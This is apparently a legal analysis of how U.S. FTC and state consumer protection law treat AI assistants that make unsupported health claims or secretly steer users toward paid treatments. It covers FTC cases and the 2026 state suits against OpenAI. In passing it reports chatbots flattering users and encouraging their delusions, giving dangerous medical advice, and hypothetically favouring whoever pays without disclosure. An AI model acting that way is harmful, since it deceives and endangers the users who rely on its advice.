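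The *Opinion and Order* (2024) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia decided liability without a trial. The court read the advertisements as claiming that the injections treated joint pain and other conditions, and that they were better than surgery, steroid injections or painkillers. One advertisement urged readers to get relief "without costly and painful surgery". Sean Morrison, a stem-cell biologist who testified for the FTC and Georgia, reviewed the products and looked for published trials. He found no competent and reliable evidence for either claim, and the defendants offered none.

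That was enough for the FTC to win on these claims without proving that the injections did not work. The defendants had also advertised FDA approval, and the FTC proved that claim false with a letter from the FDA.

In December 2024 the court permanently banned the defendants from selling stem-cell therapy and other regenerative medicine. The FTC reported that they also had to pay $1,845,000 in penalties and $3,310,146 for refunds. The Georgia Attorney General's Office said in *Carr* (2025) that the refunds would go to 479 people, or about $6,900 each. The court ordered all the payments under Georgia law because the FTC can no longer obtain refunds under the federal provision it had used.

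Other cases may be harder for an investigator than this one. Here the defendants hardly disputed the facts, and the court could read their advertisements, sales manual and training slides. An AI provider would probably have no manual of sample claims, because its model writes each answer when a user asks.

### HeHealth, DoNotPay and NextMed

The FTC has also acted against companies that sold AI or online health services, but it has concentrated on how they advertised.

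In March 2024, the start-up HeHealth launched Calmara, an app that looked for sexually transmitted infections in photographs of a partner's penis. The 19th (2024) reported that users received a "Clear!" or "Hold!!!" verdict, along with a disclaimer that the partner wasn't necessarily free of all infections. HeHealth claimed an accuracy of up to 94.4% for more than ten conditions.

In its closing letter to HeHealth, the FTC (2024) listed problems with the main study behind the claim. Some images came from people who had never had a diagnostic test, so nobody could be sure whether they were infected. The researchers trained and assessed the software on only four types of infection, and assessed it on relatively few images. Four of the five authors were HeHealth employees or paid consultants. FTC staff also doubted that software trained to spot visible symptoms could detect an infection that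 caused none.

HeHealth agreed to withdraw the app, and the FTC closed the investigation without deciding whether the company had broken the law. The agency was challenging the marketing, but HeHealth had advertised how often the app's verdicts were right, so the agency had to examine the evidence about the output. The letter doesn't mention Calmara's disclaimer.

DoNotPay's "robot lawyer" produced poor work, judging by the FTC's complaint in *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc*. If a customer wanted to sue over an assault, the chatbot asked for only a short description and then produced a half-page letter. Employees had never tested most of the legal documents and advice, and customers complained that some documents were unusable. But both counts were about marketing, chiefly the claim that the service worked like a human lawyer, and neither charged that any particular advice was deceptive.

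Two advocacy groups wanted the FTC's settlement with DoNotPay to go further. The Electronic Privacy Information Center asked for clear disclaimers that the advice might be inaccurate, and the Center for AI and Digital Policy asked for independent audits. The FTC (2025) declined both requests and described the "core deceptive conduct" as overstating what the service could do. The order requires DoNotPay to have evidence for claims about its service but doesn't directly require the advice to be good.

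The FTC's case against NextMed involved telehealth, not AI. The company sold memberships that gave people access to clinicians who could prescribe weight-loss drugs such as Wegovy. According to Frier Levitt's *FTC’s NextMed Settlement Signals Enforcement Against Telemedicine Companies*, NextMed claimed without evidence that users lost an average of 53 pounds, or 23% of their body weight. The FTC also objected to hidden costs, fake testimonials and obstacles to cancelling, and NextMed agreed to pay $150,000. Again the agency challenged the marketing and billing but not the clinicians' advice.

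Kelley Drye's *The FTC Takes a ShOt at Telehealth Program for Allegedly Deceptive Pricing* notes that this was the first complaint under FTC chair Andrew Ferguson to include a health or weight-loss claim. It also notes that the order is less specific than earlier ones about the evidence required. The current FTC therefore still enforces the evidence standard, perhaps more flexibly. None of the three cases settles whether a single generated answer can be an unsubstantiated claim.

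### What changes when a model writes the claim

The timing rule assumes that the company knows what the claim will be. A provider can find out what its assistant said about a knee injection only after the model has written it, and may never look. The provider would have a weak argument if it said the evidence was available all along because the model learned from the medical literature. An advertiser must possess the evidence and rely on it, and FTC staff want someone with suitable expertise to check that the studies are sound and apply to the product. They think that reading only the abstracts of relevant studies is not enough.

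A provider could approve a list of treatments and supported claims in advance and limit its paid recommendations to that list, much as a company gives its salespeople a script. If it instead lets the model generate its own claims about treatments that earn the provider a commission, the provider risks making claims it has no evidence for.

The provider's executives are less exposed to liability than the provider. The FTC must meet much the same test for an individual as it did for LeadClick, including some knowledge of the practice. Deliberately avoiding the truth counts as knowledge. At least until complaints arrived, an executive who had never seen an answer about knees could more plausibly claim ignorance than Peyroux, who had approved advertisements and given sales lectures.

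The wording of the answers also varies. One user may read that the injection "may help", and another that it is the best option. FTC staff consider words such as "may", "helps" and "promising" too vague to qualify a health claim, so the cautious answer could need much the same evidence as the confident one. An investigator who found one bad answer would still need to sample many more to show that it was not a fluke.

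#### Medical disclaimers

Many assistants warn that their answers can contain mistakes or are not medical advice. FTC staff say such a warning can correct a misleading claim only if it is hard to miss and easy to understand, and nothing else in the message contradicts it. The warning is inadequate if a significant minority of consumers still take away the misleading claim.

One of the staff's examples is a phone app advertised as treating acne with flashing lights. Directly below the claim, in type of the same size, the seller states that the app is for entertainment and doesn't treat any medical condition. The disclaimer is prominent, but it still fails because it contradicts the claim. An assistant that confidently recommends an injection and then denies giving medical advice has a similar problem.

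A warning in the terms of use or behind a link is even weaker. In January the federal appeals court in Atlanta largely upheld a judgment against a payments company that had falsely promised fuel discounts, according to Orrick's *Eleventh Circuit rules in favor of FTC against 'deceptive' company* (2026). Mealey's *11th Circuit Affirms Judgment For FTC In Hyperlink Dispute* (2026) reports that the court also let stand an order barring the company from hiding disclosures behind a hyperlink.

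General warnings often don't address the claim. For example, "I'm not a doctor" doesn't include any information about the evidence for the injection. "No good trial has shown that this works" would be far more informative, but it would also make it hard to explain why the assistant recommended the injection.

#### Claims that are true for other people

A claim that is true for one group can mislead people outside it. In one of the staff's examples, a supplement relieves fatigue caused by a mineral deficiency, but fewer than 2% of the people who see the advertisement have that deficiency. In another, a tea improves alertness in people with poor blood flow to the brain, but that doesn't show it would help healthy adults.

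The FTC judges an advertisement from the viewpoint of the audience it targets, and an assistant's personal answer arguably has an audience of one. The assistant may know, for example, that its user is 70, has severe arthritis and takes an antidepressant. If courts treat that user as the audience, the provider would need evidence that applies to people like them. The same reasoning would sometimes help providers. An assistant could recommend a mineral supplement without qualification to someone deficient in that mineral, which a magazine advertiser can't do because it has to write for all its readers at once.

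### The unproven-treatment case, claim by claim

Suppose the user says she is 70, her arthritic knee keeps her awake, and she would like to avoid surgery. The assistant recommends the stem-cell injection in the words below.

| The assistant's words | What she would understand | Evidence needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Stem-cell injections can relieve arthritis pain." | The injection works. | A randomised trial showing more relief than in a comparison group | Unsubstantiated |
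| "They are clinically shown to rebuild cartilage." | Trials in people have proved this. | Those trials | False if the trials don't exist |
| "Many patients feel better within weeks." | The injection made them better. | A randomised trial, not patients' reports | Unsubstantiated, even if many do feel better |
| "You sound like a good candidate." | It will probably work for her. | Trials in people like her | Unsubstantiated |
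| "It could spare you a knee replacement." | It is a real alternative to surgery. | Trials that support the comparison | Unsubstantiated |
| "The clinic charges $5,000." | That is the price. | The clinic's price list | True |
| "I'm not a doctor, so check with one." | The assistant is being careful. | None | Doesn't correct the other claims |

A court would also consider the answer as a whole. Its net impression is that the injection will ease her pain and may replace surgery. This is close to what the Georgia defendants claimed, and some of the wording is similar. A video advertisement in that case described an injection as "clinically shown to regenerate damaged cartilage", and the training video called the imaginary customer "a really good candidate". Deleting the line about cartilage would remove the strongest claim, but the user would still believe the injection works.

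The provider needs evidence for these claims if the recommendation is its own advertising. The clinic probably needs it too, even if it never suggested any wording. In the staff's closest example, a company pays a blogger to review a supplement and is liable when she writes, on her own initiative, that it cures acid reflux. A clinic that pays $500 for each booking would have trouble arguing that its case is different.

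### When the claims are true, or nobody paid for them

The FTC has no grounds under its evidence standard to challenge the claims in the *costlier-equivalent case*. The treatment in the $250 subscription works as well as the assistant says, and the provider can produce the trials. FTC staff recognise that paying extra for a product that is no better than a cheaper one harms the buyer. But they cite this harm as a reason to demand stronger evidence for a claim, and the claims here already have that evidence.

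The FTC would have an ordinary deception case if the assistant had called the subscription more effective than the $15 generic. It could also argue that any recommendation implies that no equally good option costs much less. That implication is faint enough that a court would probably want a survey of users, which might show that they understand only that the subscription is one good choice. Without a survey, the FTC has to base its case on what the assistant left out.

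In the *unpaid-error case*, every row of the table still applies, and the claims are just as unsupported. But the duty to hold evidence falls on advertisers, and the provider is advertising only its assistant, not the injection. If the provider advertised that its assistant gives accurate advice about treatments, the FTC's criticisms of Calmara suggest the agency would check who paid the testers and whether they had reliable correct answers to compare against, used enough questions, and covered every condition in the advertising.

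Good test results would protect the provider but not the patient with the bad knee. If 300 million people each asked one question a week and the assistant answered 99% of the questions correctly, the provider could truthfully advertise 99% accuracy while the assistant gave 3 million wrong answers a week.

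## Judging undisclosed payment and hidden steering under the FTC Act

In the costlier-equivalent case, the assistant doesn't mention that the telehealth company pays the provider $50 a month for each subscriber, or that a $15 generic works as well as the $250 subscription. The FTC has dealt with hidden payments for decades, in newspapers, infomercials, search engines and comparison sites. It has much less precedent on whether a seller must mention a cheaper alternative.

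### Precedents on hidden payment

The FTC's Endorsement Guides explain how section 5 applies to recommendations a seller pays for. They define an endorsement as a promotional message that consumers are likely to take as the view of someone other than the seller. If the endorser has a material connection to the seller that the audience wouldn't expect, the FTC wants a clear disclosure. The Guides aren't binding law, so the agency still has to prove deception in each case.

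The FTC wrote the Guides with human endorsers in mind, and it is unclear whether software can be an endorser. In 2023 it widened the definition to include anything that appears to be a person, a group or an institution, partly because of virtual influencers (computer-generated characters with their own social media accounts). An assistant does not clearly fit this definition, since most users know they are talking to a program. An investigator can avoid the question by treating the provider as the endorser. A company is an institution, and users are likely to think the recommendation comes from the provider, not from the telehealth company. On that reading, the $50 a month is a material connection that the provider has to disclose.

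In a stricter example in the Guides, a website ranks wireless headphones and takes money from manufacturers in return for higher positions. The FTC considers the rankings deceptive even if the site never claimed to be objective. Disclosing that manufacturers pay the site isn't enough, because the payments determine the order. If the site earned commissions that had no effect on the order, a clear disclosure would be enough. The same distinction applies to an assistant, so an investigator has a much stronger case with evidence that a payment changed the recommendation than with evidence only that a payment existed.

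Under the FTC's 2015 policy on advertisements that look like editorial content, an advertisement is deceptive if people are likely to mistake it for independent material, even if everything it claims about the product is true. The agency had already applied this idea to a newspaper advertisement laid out like a restaurant column and to infomercials that imitated talk shows. A labelled advertisement below an assistant's answer should satisfy the policy, but a paid recommendation in the assistant's ordinary prose probably doesn't, and the provider can't defend it by proving that the product works.

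Search engines are a closer comparison. In 2002, after a complaint from the consumer group Commercial Alert, FTC staff told search companies to separate paid results clearly from unpaid ones. They wrote again in 2013 because the labels and shading had become harder to notice. They reasoned that people expect search results to be ranked by relevance, so an unlabeled result that ranks higher because of a payment misleads them. The 2013 letter also covered voice search, where staff wanted disclosures that listeners could hear and understand. Ten years later Michael Atleson, an FTC staff attorney, applied the idea to chatbots, writing on the agency's website that people should know if an answer steers them to a product because of a commercial relationship. These are only staff views, but the reasoning is at least as strong for an assistant, which may recommend one treatment where a search engine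 would list ten links.

LendEDU, a website that compared student loans and other financial products, told visitors that payments did not affect its rankings. The FTC alleged that it was selling positions and star ratings to lenders. The FTC didn't have to show that any of the promoted loans were bad, because it was challenging LendEDU's claim about how it chose them. LendEDU settled in 2020 and paid $350,000, so no court tested this theory. A provider that called its treatment advice impartial when its recommendation depended on the telehealth company's $50 would be making much the same kind of false claim.

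### When a provider promises that ads don't affect answers

OpenAI has similarly promised that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. Because this is a factual claim about how a product works, the FTC could sue if it were false without arguing about what users infer from silence, and it would presume that the claim mattered to them. Slogans are harder to sue over. In *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, Sayyed (2026) classifies phrases such as "Meet your thinking partner" as puffery, the legal term for vague boasting that nobody takes literally.

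A provider could break such a promise through the model's input or the system prompt, the two routes that the experiments tested. It could also break it without telling the model about any advertiser. Suppose the provider tries out two versions of its model on the public and keeps the one that brings in more advertising revenue. If that version earns more because it recommends treatments that advertisers sell, advertising has influenced the answers, perhaps without any employee intending it.

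The provider also needs evidence for the promise at the time it makes it. Engineering records might show that the advertising system never passes anything to the model. That would be good evidence about inputs and system prompts, but not about what the company rewarded during training. A better test would put the same health questions to versions of the model from before and after advertising began, and check whether recommendations had moved toward the advertisers. Nobody has shown that OpenAI's advertisements influence ChatGPT's answers.

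A provider that promises "ads do not influence answers" might keep its ads separate from the answers and still take the telehealth company's commission, which people in the trade might not call an ad. Many users would probably understand that promise to mean that nobody pays for the advice. If that reading is reasonable, the provider is liable for it, though a court might want a survey first. Promises can also go out of date, as the health passage in OpenAI's February announcement did. OpenAI could answer that it published its current policy elsewhere, but a user who found only the announcement would have had no reason to look.

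### The FTC's proposed statement of July 2026

The FTC may soon have a broader theory that doesn't depend on an express promise. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to explain how the ban on deception applies to AI models, mainly as part of a campaign against state AI laws. The result was the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which the commissioners approved as a proposal by two votes to none and released on July 1. The argument runs as follows:

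1. *AI companies make a promise.* They market their products as tools that aim for the best output possible within the limits of technology and resources. Part of this promise is explicit and part of it is implied.
2. *People rely on the promise.* Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* (2026) notes that the FTC mentions health among the subjects on which consumers trust AI. The agency also cites a finding that users accept answers without further fact-checking more than 90% of the time.
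3. *They therefore expect accuracy by default.* The FTC accepts that an AI system may pursue several objectives at once, and that users will often expect this.
4. *Secret steering breaks the promise.* Companies that "steer the outputs of their AI systems toward unexpected objectives" are likely to deceive people unless they disclose it adequately, according to a passage quoted in Reed Smith's *FTC Proposes Policy Prohibiting Deceptive Steering of AI Products and Services* (2026).

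The FTC treats hallucinations, which are errors caused by the technology's limitations, as a different matter, so the unpaid-error case is excluded. But this exclusion depends on what the company knew and decided. If the developer noticed that clinics' marketing in the training text was skewing the advice and chose not to correct it, the FTC could argue that the error had become a design decision.

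Companies can avoid liability by telling users what the system is designed to do. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) explains that the FTC would not accept a disclaimer buried in the terms of service, and that a single notice that later disappears into fine print would probably not be enough. The further a system departs from what users expect, the more prominent and persistent the disclosure has to be.

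Comments closed on July 31. The Federal Register, the government's official journal, still listed the statement as a proposal at the end of August, so anyone relying on it should check whether the FTC has since adopted, changed or dropped it.

### Whether the statement covers steering for money

The proposal's examples concern politics. In one, a company trains a model to correct what the company sees as historical injustices. When the FTC (2026) announced the proposal, its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, asked for comments on "the subversion of AI systems for ideological ends". Little in the proposal suggests that the FTC was thinking about telehealth commissions.

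The FTC's reasoning extends beyond its examples. The FTC says the law applies to companies "[w]hether motivated by profit, shaping public opinion, or anything else". It would be odd if secretly steering users toward a political view were deceptive but secretly steering them toward a $250 subscription were not. The law firm blog Inside Privacy (2026) also reads the FTC's proposal as covering "ideological or other objectives". Moriarty (2026), in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, argues that users might reasonably expect product recommendations to serve their interests rather than those of paid partners or advertisers. If so, a provider has to meet that expectation or clearly disclose that it won't.

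The main difficulty is that an assistant that steers users to a costlier but equivalent treatment may give no inaccurate information, while the FTC's proposal is about suppressing accuracy. The FTC would have to rely on its argument about objectives. Someone who asks about treatment for a long-term condition wants to know what would be best for them, and the provider has secretly added an aim of its own. The FTC's case is easiest to make if the user asked for the cheapest treatment that works. It is weaker if users of a free assistant already assume that sellers pay for some recommendations, which the FTC could find out by asking them.

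The proposal's reasoning therefore covers hidden commercial steering, probably better than it covers ideology. It is less clear whether the current FTC would use it this way. Moriarty thinks this FTC is unlikely to pursue AI companies aggressively, and points out that Ferguson earlier objected to a complaint about Snapchat's chatbot, calling its use of section 5 wrong and contrary to the First Amendment. A later FTC could apply the same reasoning to sales commissions.

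### Objections to the statement

#### Free speech

Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026), in *Comments of TechFreedom*, object that the FTC has never policed the accuracy of noncommercial speech. Encyclopedia publishers promised impartiality for most of the 20th century, but the agency pursued them over their sales practices, not bias. In 2004 its chairman declined to investigate the Fox News slogan "Fair and Balanced" because he couldn't judge the slogan without judging the news. Three digital rights groups, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF, imagine the same policy for newspapers in *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026). Under it, a newspaper that put ideology ahead of accuracy would have to change its editorial practices or print a disclaimer prominent enough to satisfy a federal agency. Both comments rely on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme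 Court said that correcting the balance of private speech is not the government's job.

These objections to policing a chatbot's politics are strong, but they carry little weight against policing a hidden commission. Szóka and colleagues accept that when an assistant gives product advice because of a hidden financial interest, "such surreptitious advertising may, of course, be deceptive". They also discuss the FTC's suit against Agora Financial, which published a book about type 2 diabetes. The court found two misrepresentations in the advertising for the book but refused to assess whether evidence supported the book's medical claims, because Agora had no commercial interest in anything the book recommended. A provider that earns $50 a month from the subscription does have such an interest.

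Requiring a company to disclose payment is also easier to defend. Under *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court decision, the government can generally make companies disclose plain facts such as "We earn $50 a month if you subscribe." A statement that the company has put ideology above accuracy is not that kind of fact, because it would force the company to describe its own values in terms it may reject.

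#### Evidence and authority

Sayyed, who ran the FTC's policy planning office from 2018 to 2021, supports the general principle but thinks the agency has skipped steps. Its 1983 policy requires evidence of what consumers understand if an implied claim isn't clear from the wording. In the proposal, the FTC instead derives one promise for the whole industry from different companies' slogans. The fact-checking figure doesn't provide that evidence, because people who rely on an answer may still expect the assistant to balance accuracy against safety, legality and tone. The research centre ICLE adds that providers use their terms to warn users about errors. OpenAI, for example, tells them that output "may not always be accurate".

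In a case about payment, the FTC could answer this objection by surveying one assistant's users. It might ask whether they think anyone pays for the recommendations, and whether they would choose differently if they knew about the $50. The warnings that ICLE lists don't settle either question. A user who knows that an assistant makes mistakes might check a surprising claim, but the claims about the subscription are true and would pass the check.

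A policy statement also can't create new legal duties. To do that, the FTC would have to write a rule through a slow procedure with hearings and judicial review. Since 2024, courts have interpreted statutes such as the FTC Act without deferring to the agency's view. EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) disputes that the agency can use a statement to override state AI laws. The FTC could still sue over a hidden commission under section 5, citing LendEDU without mentioning the new statement.

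#### Vagueness

Critics also say that nobody can tell which steering the FTC would forbid. ZwillGen's *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026) argues that the agency misunderstands how companies build AI systems. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF explain that a language model that has only learned to predict text has little practical use, so developers train it further, often on people's judgments about which answers are better. Every assistant is therefore the product of choices, and there is no unaltered version to compare it with. The FTC concedes in a footnote that the exact line may be hard to draw. Sayyed notes that refusing a request on safety grounds also departs from the user's objective, yet the FTC exempts some refusals without explaining why they aren't deceptive.

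Hidden steering is much easier to judge when a commission is involved. An investigator only needs to find out whether the provider took money and then instructed or trained the model to favour whoever paid, not what a perfectly neutral answer would have been. Sayyed wants the FTC to treat all undisclosed aims alike and to confine itself to things it can verify, such as whether a system followed a stated constraint. Under that narrower approach, the FTC could still act against a provider whose assistant had instructions to promote the $250 subscription and did so when a user asked for the cheapest effective treatment.

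### Rytr and the makers of tools

Rytr's AI writing tool could write customer reviews, among many other things. A subscriber typed a few words and got a detailed review, often with details the subscriber hadn't supplied. The FTC's 2024 complaint included an unfairness claim and alleged that some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of reviews. The FTC's order barred Rytr from offering any service that wrote customer reviews. Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented, and the FTC withdrew the order after he became chairman.

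PPC Land reports that the FTC cites the withdrawal in its July proposal as evidence that the agency avoids burdening AI innovation. The current agency therefore seems willing to interpret AI companies' marketing as making broad promises, but reluctant to blame a toolmaker for what its customers do.

The provider in the costlier-equivalent case can't rely on the withdrawal, because its own assistant makes the recommendation, though a developer that only rents out the model probably can. A company that sells software for placing sponsors in chatbots' answers falls between the two. It can compare itself to Rytr if customers can use the software to insert labelled advertisements, since that is an obvious lawful purpose, but the comparison fails if the main selling point is that users won't notice the sponsor.

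### What an adequate disclosure would contain

The FTC holds payment disclosures to the same standard as medical disclaimers, and it wants online ones to be unavoidable. A provider can't meet that standard just by adding a label, because the FTC judges the net impression.

In the book experiment, labels and a warning had no statistically significant effect on what people chose. This doesn't prove that such labels are legally inadequate, because deception law protects people's ability to choose knowing the relevant facts. A provider hasn't deceived someone who understands the payment and still prefers the subscription. But users can't tell from the word "Sponsored" that the payment determined which treatment the assistant recommended.

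For the costlier-equivalent case, the options compare roughly like this:

| Disclosure | What the user would learn | Likely result under section 5 |
|---|---|---|
| "We may earn money from partners", in the terms of use | Almost nothing, since few people would read it | Inadequate |
| "Sponsored", beside the name of the subscription | Somebody paid for something | Doubtful if the rest reads as impartial advice |
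| "We earn $50 a month if you subscribe", just before the recommendation | Who benefits, and by how much | Probably adequate if the payment did not decide the recommendation |
| "This is an advertisement. We are promoting this service because it pays us." | The recommendation is not independent advice | Probably adequate as to the payment |
| The same, plus "A $15 generic works equally well" | Everything needed to compare the two | Adequate |

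The disclosure in the third row is the most natural, but the headphone example suggests that it is not enough if payment decided the result. The provider then has to stop letting payment decide, or present the recommendation as an advertisement, which few users would mistake for medical advice. This may be why ChatGPT's separate advertisement below the answer is easier to defend than any label inside the answer.

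An assistant has to disclose payment with each paid recommendation, because someone with a long-term condition may use it for months, and a single early notice does little to inform them about later recommendations. If the assistant speaks its answers, it has to speak the disclosure too. The user may also ask, "Does anyone pay you to recommend this?" If the assistant answers no when the provider earns a commission, the provider has made an express false claim, and a correct label elsewhere on the screen would not excuse it. The provider should therefore give the model information about the commission for answering such questions, even if it withholds that information from the step in which the model chooses a treatment.

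Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF suggest that the government might lawfully require companies to publish their system prompts. They cite a 2026 study in which 89% of participants supported some transparency of this kind. A published instruction to favour the telehealth company would be valuable evidence for researchers and investigators. But few patients would read the prompt, and it wouldn't reveal a preference the developer had trained into the model.

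### The unmentioned generic and the unfairness test

An assistant that discloses the payment can still leave out the $15 generic, and the law on deception may not require the assistant to mention it. The leading decision is *International Harvester* (1984), about a manufacturer whose tractors could spray hot fuel when someone opened the tank. FTC staff argued that selling a tractor implies that it is reasonably safe, so saying nothing about the danger was deceptive. The commissioners disagreed because they thought treating pure silence as deception would expand the concept "virtually without limits". They held instead that the company's failure to warn people was unfair.

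Whether the assistant's silence is a pure omission depends on the question. A user who asks "What are my options?" and gets a list without the generic has been told a half-truth, because the list appears complete. A user who asks only how the subscription works has a weaker complaint, since shops don't ordinarily advertise their competitors' prices. Most requests for a recommendation are probably closer to the first question, because recommending one treatment implies having considered the others.

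Unfairness doesn't require a misleading impression, but the FTC would have to satisfy each part of the test:

- *Substantial injury.* The 10,000 users together overspend by $28.2 million a year. This is an ordinary financial loss, unlike the discomfort of reading an answer with an unwelcome political slant.
- *Not reasonably avoidable.* Users could ask a pharmacist or another assistant. But Sayyed points out that the existence of alternatives isn't enough if the company conceals the practice and it is hard to detect. A user who has no reason to doubt the advice has no reason to look elsewhere.
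- *Not outweighed by benefits.* The provider would say that commissions keep the assistant free. They bring in $6 million, less than a quarter of what users overspend, and the rest goes to the telehealth company. The provider's better argument is that some users value the subscription's convenience, which would reduce the net injury.

The FTC would have a good unfairness case as long as the payment stayed hidden. The case would be much harder if the provider disclosed the payment prominently but still left out the generic, because the provider could argue that users were warned and could have compared prices. The FTC might cite the book experiment to show that warnings don't help much. A court could reply that unfairness law protects people from obstacles to free choice, and that a user's failure to act on a clear warning isn't one.

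ICLE argues that the First Amendment forbids an unfairness claim over misleading chatbot answers because the claim would treat speech itself as the injury. But when an assistant steers a user to a costlier equivalent product, the injury is the extra money the user spends, and the FTC could direct its order at the secret instruction to favour the payer rather than at the recommendation. The FTC took no position on unfairness in its July proposal.

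Unfairness might also apply to the unpaid-error case, but only in unusual circumstances. One wrong answer about a knee injection is hardly a business practice, and the FTC would have to weigh the harm against the benefits of free answers for hundreds of millions of people. The case for unfairness would be stronger if the provider learned that its assistant regularly sent patients to stem-cell clinics, could have corrected this at little expense, and did nothing. The provider would then resemble International Harvester, which had known for years that its tractors could spray fuel.

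## Using state consumer protection law

State attorneys general can act without waiting for the FTC. Nine of them sued OpenAI under their own states' consumer protection acts between June and October 2026, alleging harms that include dangerous medical advice.

### How state acts differ from the FTC Act

Many state acts copy the wording of section 5, and some require judges to consider the FTC's interpretations of it. Florida's courts must give those interpretations great weight. The FTC's Endorsement Guides treat a ranking as deceptive if its order secretly depends on payment, so they would help a plaintiff in Florida even though they are not binding.

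Most of the differences between state law and the FTC Act favour whoever brings the case. Nearly every state lets consumers sue, which the FTC Act doesn't, and some states allow double or triple damages. The FTC usually can't collect a penalty for a first violation of section 5, while a state often can. Florida's maximum is $10,000 for each wilful violation, and a violation is wilful if the company knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive.

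State law can also define unfairness more broadly. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI relies on a Florida Supreme Court decision that treats a practice as unfair if it offends established public policy and is unethical, oppressive or substantially injurious to consumers. This test resembles the one the FTC used in the 1970s, before Congress narrowed it. The state argues that OpenAI's conduct is also unfair under the narrower modern test, which some Florida appeals courts have applied.

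Most states don't require proof that a company meant to deceive anyone, but Kansas forbids leaving out an important fact only if the omission is wilful. A state rarely has to prove that the consumer acted because of the deception (reliance), but a private plaintiff may have to.

| State | Who can sue | What the company must have known or intended | Whether a consumer must prove reliance | A gap that matters for health advice |
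|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | The state and consumers | Nothing, except for penalties | No, if the practice would mislead a reasonable consumer | No claims for personal injury |
| Texas | The state and consumers | Usually nothing, but silence must be meant to induce a purchase | Yes, in most deception claims | Much professional advice is exempt |
| California (Unfair Competition Law) | The state, local prosecutors and consumers who lost money | Nothing | Usually, in deception claims | Private plaintiffs can't recover damages, only money the company should give back |
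| New York | The state, and consumers for deception only | Nothing | No, but the deception must have injured them | Consumers can't sue over unfair or abusive practices |

Florida's consumer protection law excludes personal injury claims, so a patient whose condition worsened while she relied on bad advice would have to sue for negligence instead. The law also exempts publishers that carry other people's material without knowing it breaks the law. This exemption would help a provider that displayed a clinic's advertisement, but not one whose own model generated the recommendation.

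Texas exempts professional services that consist of advice, judgment or opinion from its consumer protection law, but the exemption doesn't cover outright misstatements of fact or deliberately withholding information to win a sale. A provider that claimed this exemption would have to describe its assistant's answers as professional advice, which is awkward for a company without a medical licence.

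A provider might also argue that a free assistant involves no trade. The Florida Attorney General answers that users give OpenAI "valuable consumer data" in return, and Florida's definition of trade covers providing a service "whether by sale, rental, or otherwise". Texas is stricter, because a private plaintiff must have sought to buy or lease something. A patient who paid for a knee injection meets that condition, even if the assistant was free.

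### Accuracy claims in Texas and safety claims in Florida

In September 2024 Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose generative AI summarised patients' conditions for staff at several large Texas hospitals. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. Ken Paxton, the state's attorney general, concluded that this figure was probably inaccurate and might have misled the hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty. It agreed to explain what its accuracy figures mean and how it calculates them, or have an independent auditor check them. It also agreed to warn customers about harmful uses and disclose financial ties to anyone who promotes its products.

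Texas used the same legal theory against Pieces that the FTC used against DoNotPay. That theory doesn't depend on whether anyone paid for a particular answer. But Pieces had made its claims to hospitals, which can ask a vendor for test data, and the settlement gave patients nothing.

States then turned to consumer chatbots. In December 2025, more than 40 attorneys general wrote to OpenAI and other AI companies about chatbot answers that flatter users or encourage their delusions. They warned that these answers could break state laws, including laws against giving mental health advice without a licence. They also asked the companies to keep safety decisions separate from revenue decisions, which was the closest they came to addressing paid advice.

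On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. It also sued Sam Altman personally. According to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), the central accusation is that OpenAI aggressively marketed ChatGPT as safe while it gave dangerous medical advice, helped users plan killings and gave instructions to children considering suicide. Four of the ten counts rely on the state's consumer protection act. The others include negligence, defective design and public nuisance.

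In the medical part of the Florida Attorney General's case, the state first alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT on social media as a way to manage one's healthcare without disclosing that it can be wrong. The state then cites a study by Andrew Bean and colleagues in which members of the public used AI to work out what was wrong with a patient. Two users described nearly identical symptoms of bleeding around the brain. The AI told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

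Florida says this study found that people misdiagnose just as often with AI as without it, which is roughly right. But when given the full written cases, the models alone identified a relevant condition about 95% of the time, while people using the same models did so in only about a third of cases. OpenAI could argue that users left out important details or overlooked correct suggestions. Florida could reply that OpenAI advertises to ordinary people, so it needs evidence of how well they do with the product.

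Florida also describes the death of Sam Nelson, a Texas teenager. According to his parents' lawsuit, ChatGPT told him he could safely combine kratom, a herbal supplement, with the anti-anxiety drug Xanax. His parents allege that this advice was fatal, but no one had paid OpenAI to recommend the drugs as a treatment.

One of the four consumer protection counts concerns children's data. Florida says it is not bringing a federal claim, but argues that breaking the federal law on children's online privacy is also an unfair practice under state law. A Florida plaintiff in a health case could, for example, try to use a violation of section 12 of the FTC Act in the same way, if the court accepts that the assistant's answer was an advertisement.

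### The eight suits of October 2026

On October 14, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the suits share lawyers and long identical passages. The states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents. They also dispute that ChatGPT is "trustworthy and reliable", and list dangerous medical advice among its physical harms and poor tax advice among its financial harms.

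The claims differ by state. Nebraska relies on two general consumer statutes and a law on designing online services for children, according to KVSH's *Hilgers Files Suit Against ChatGPT* (2026). Iowa adds a count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. The states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026).

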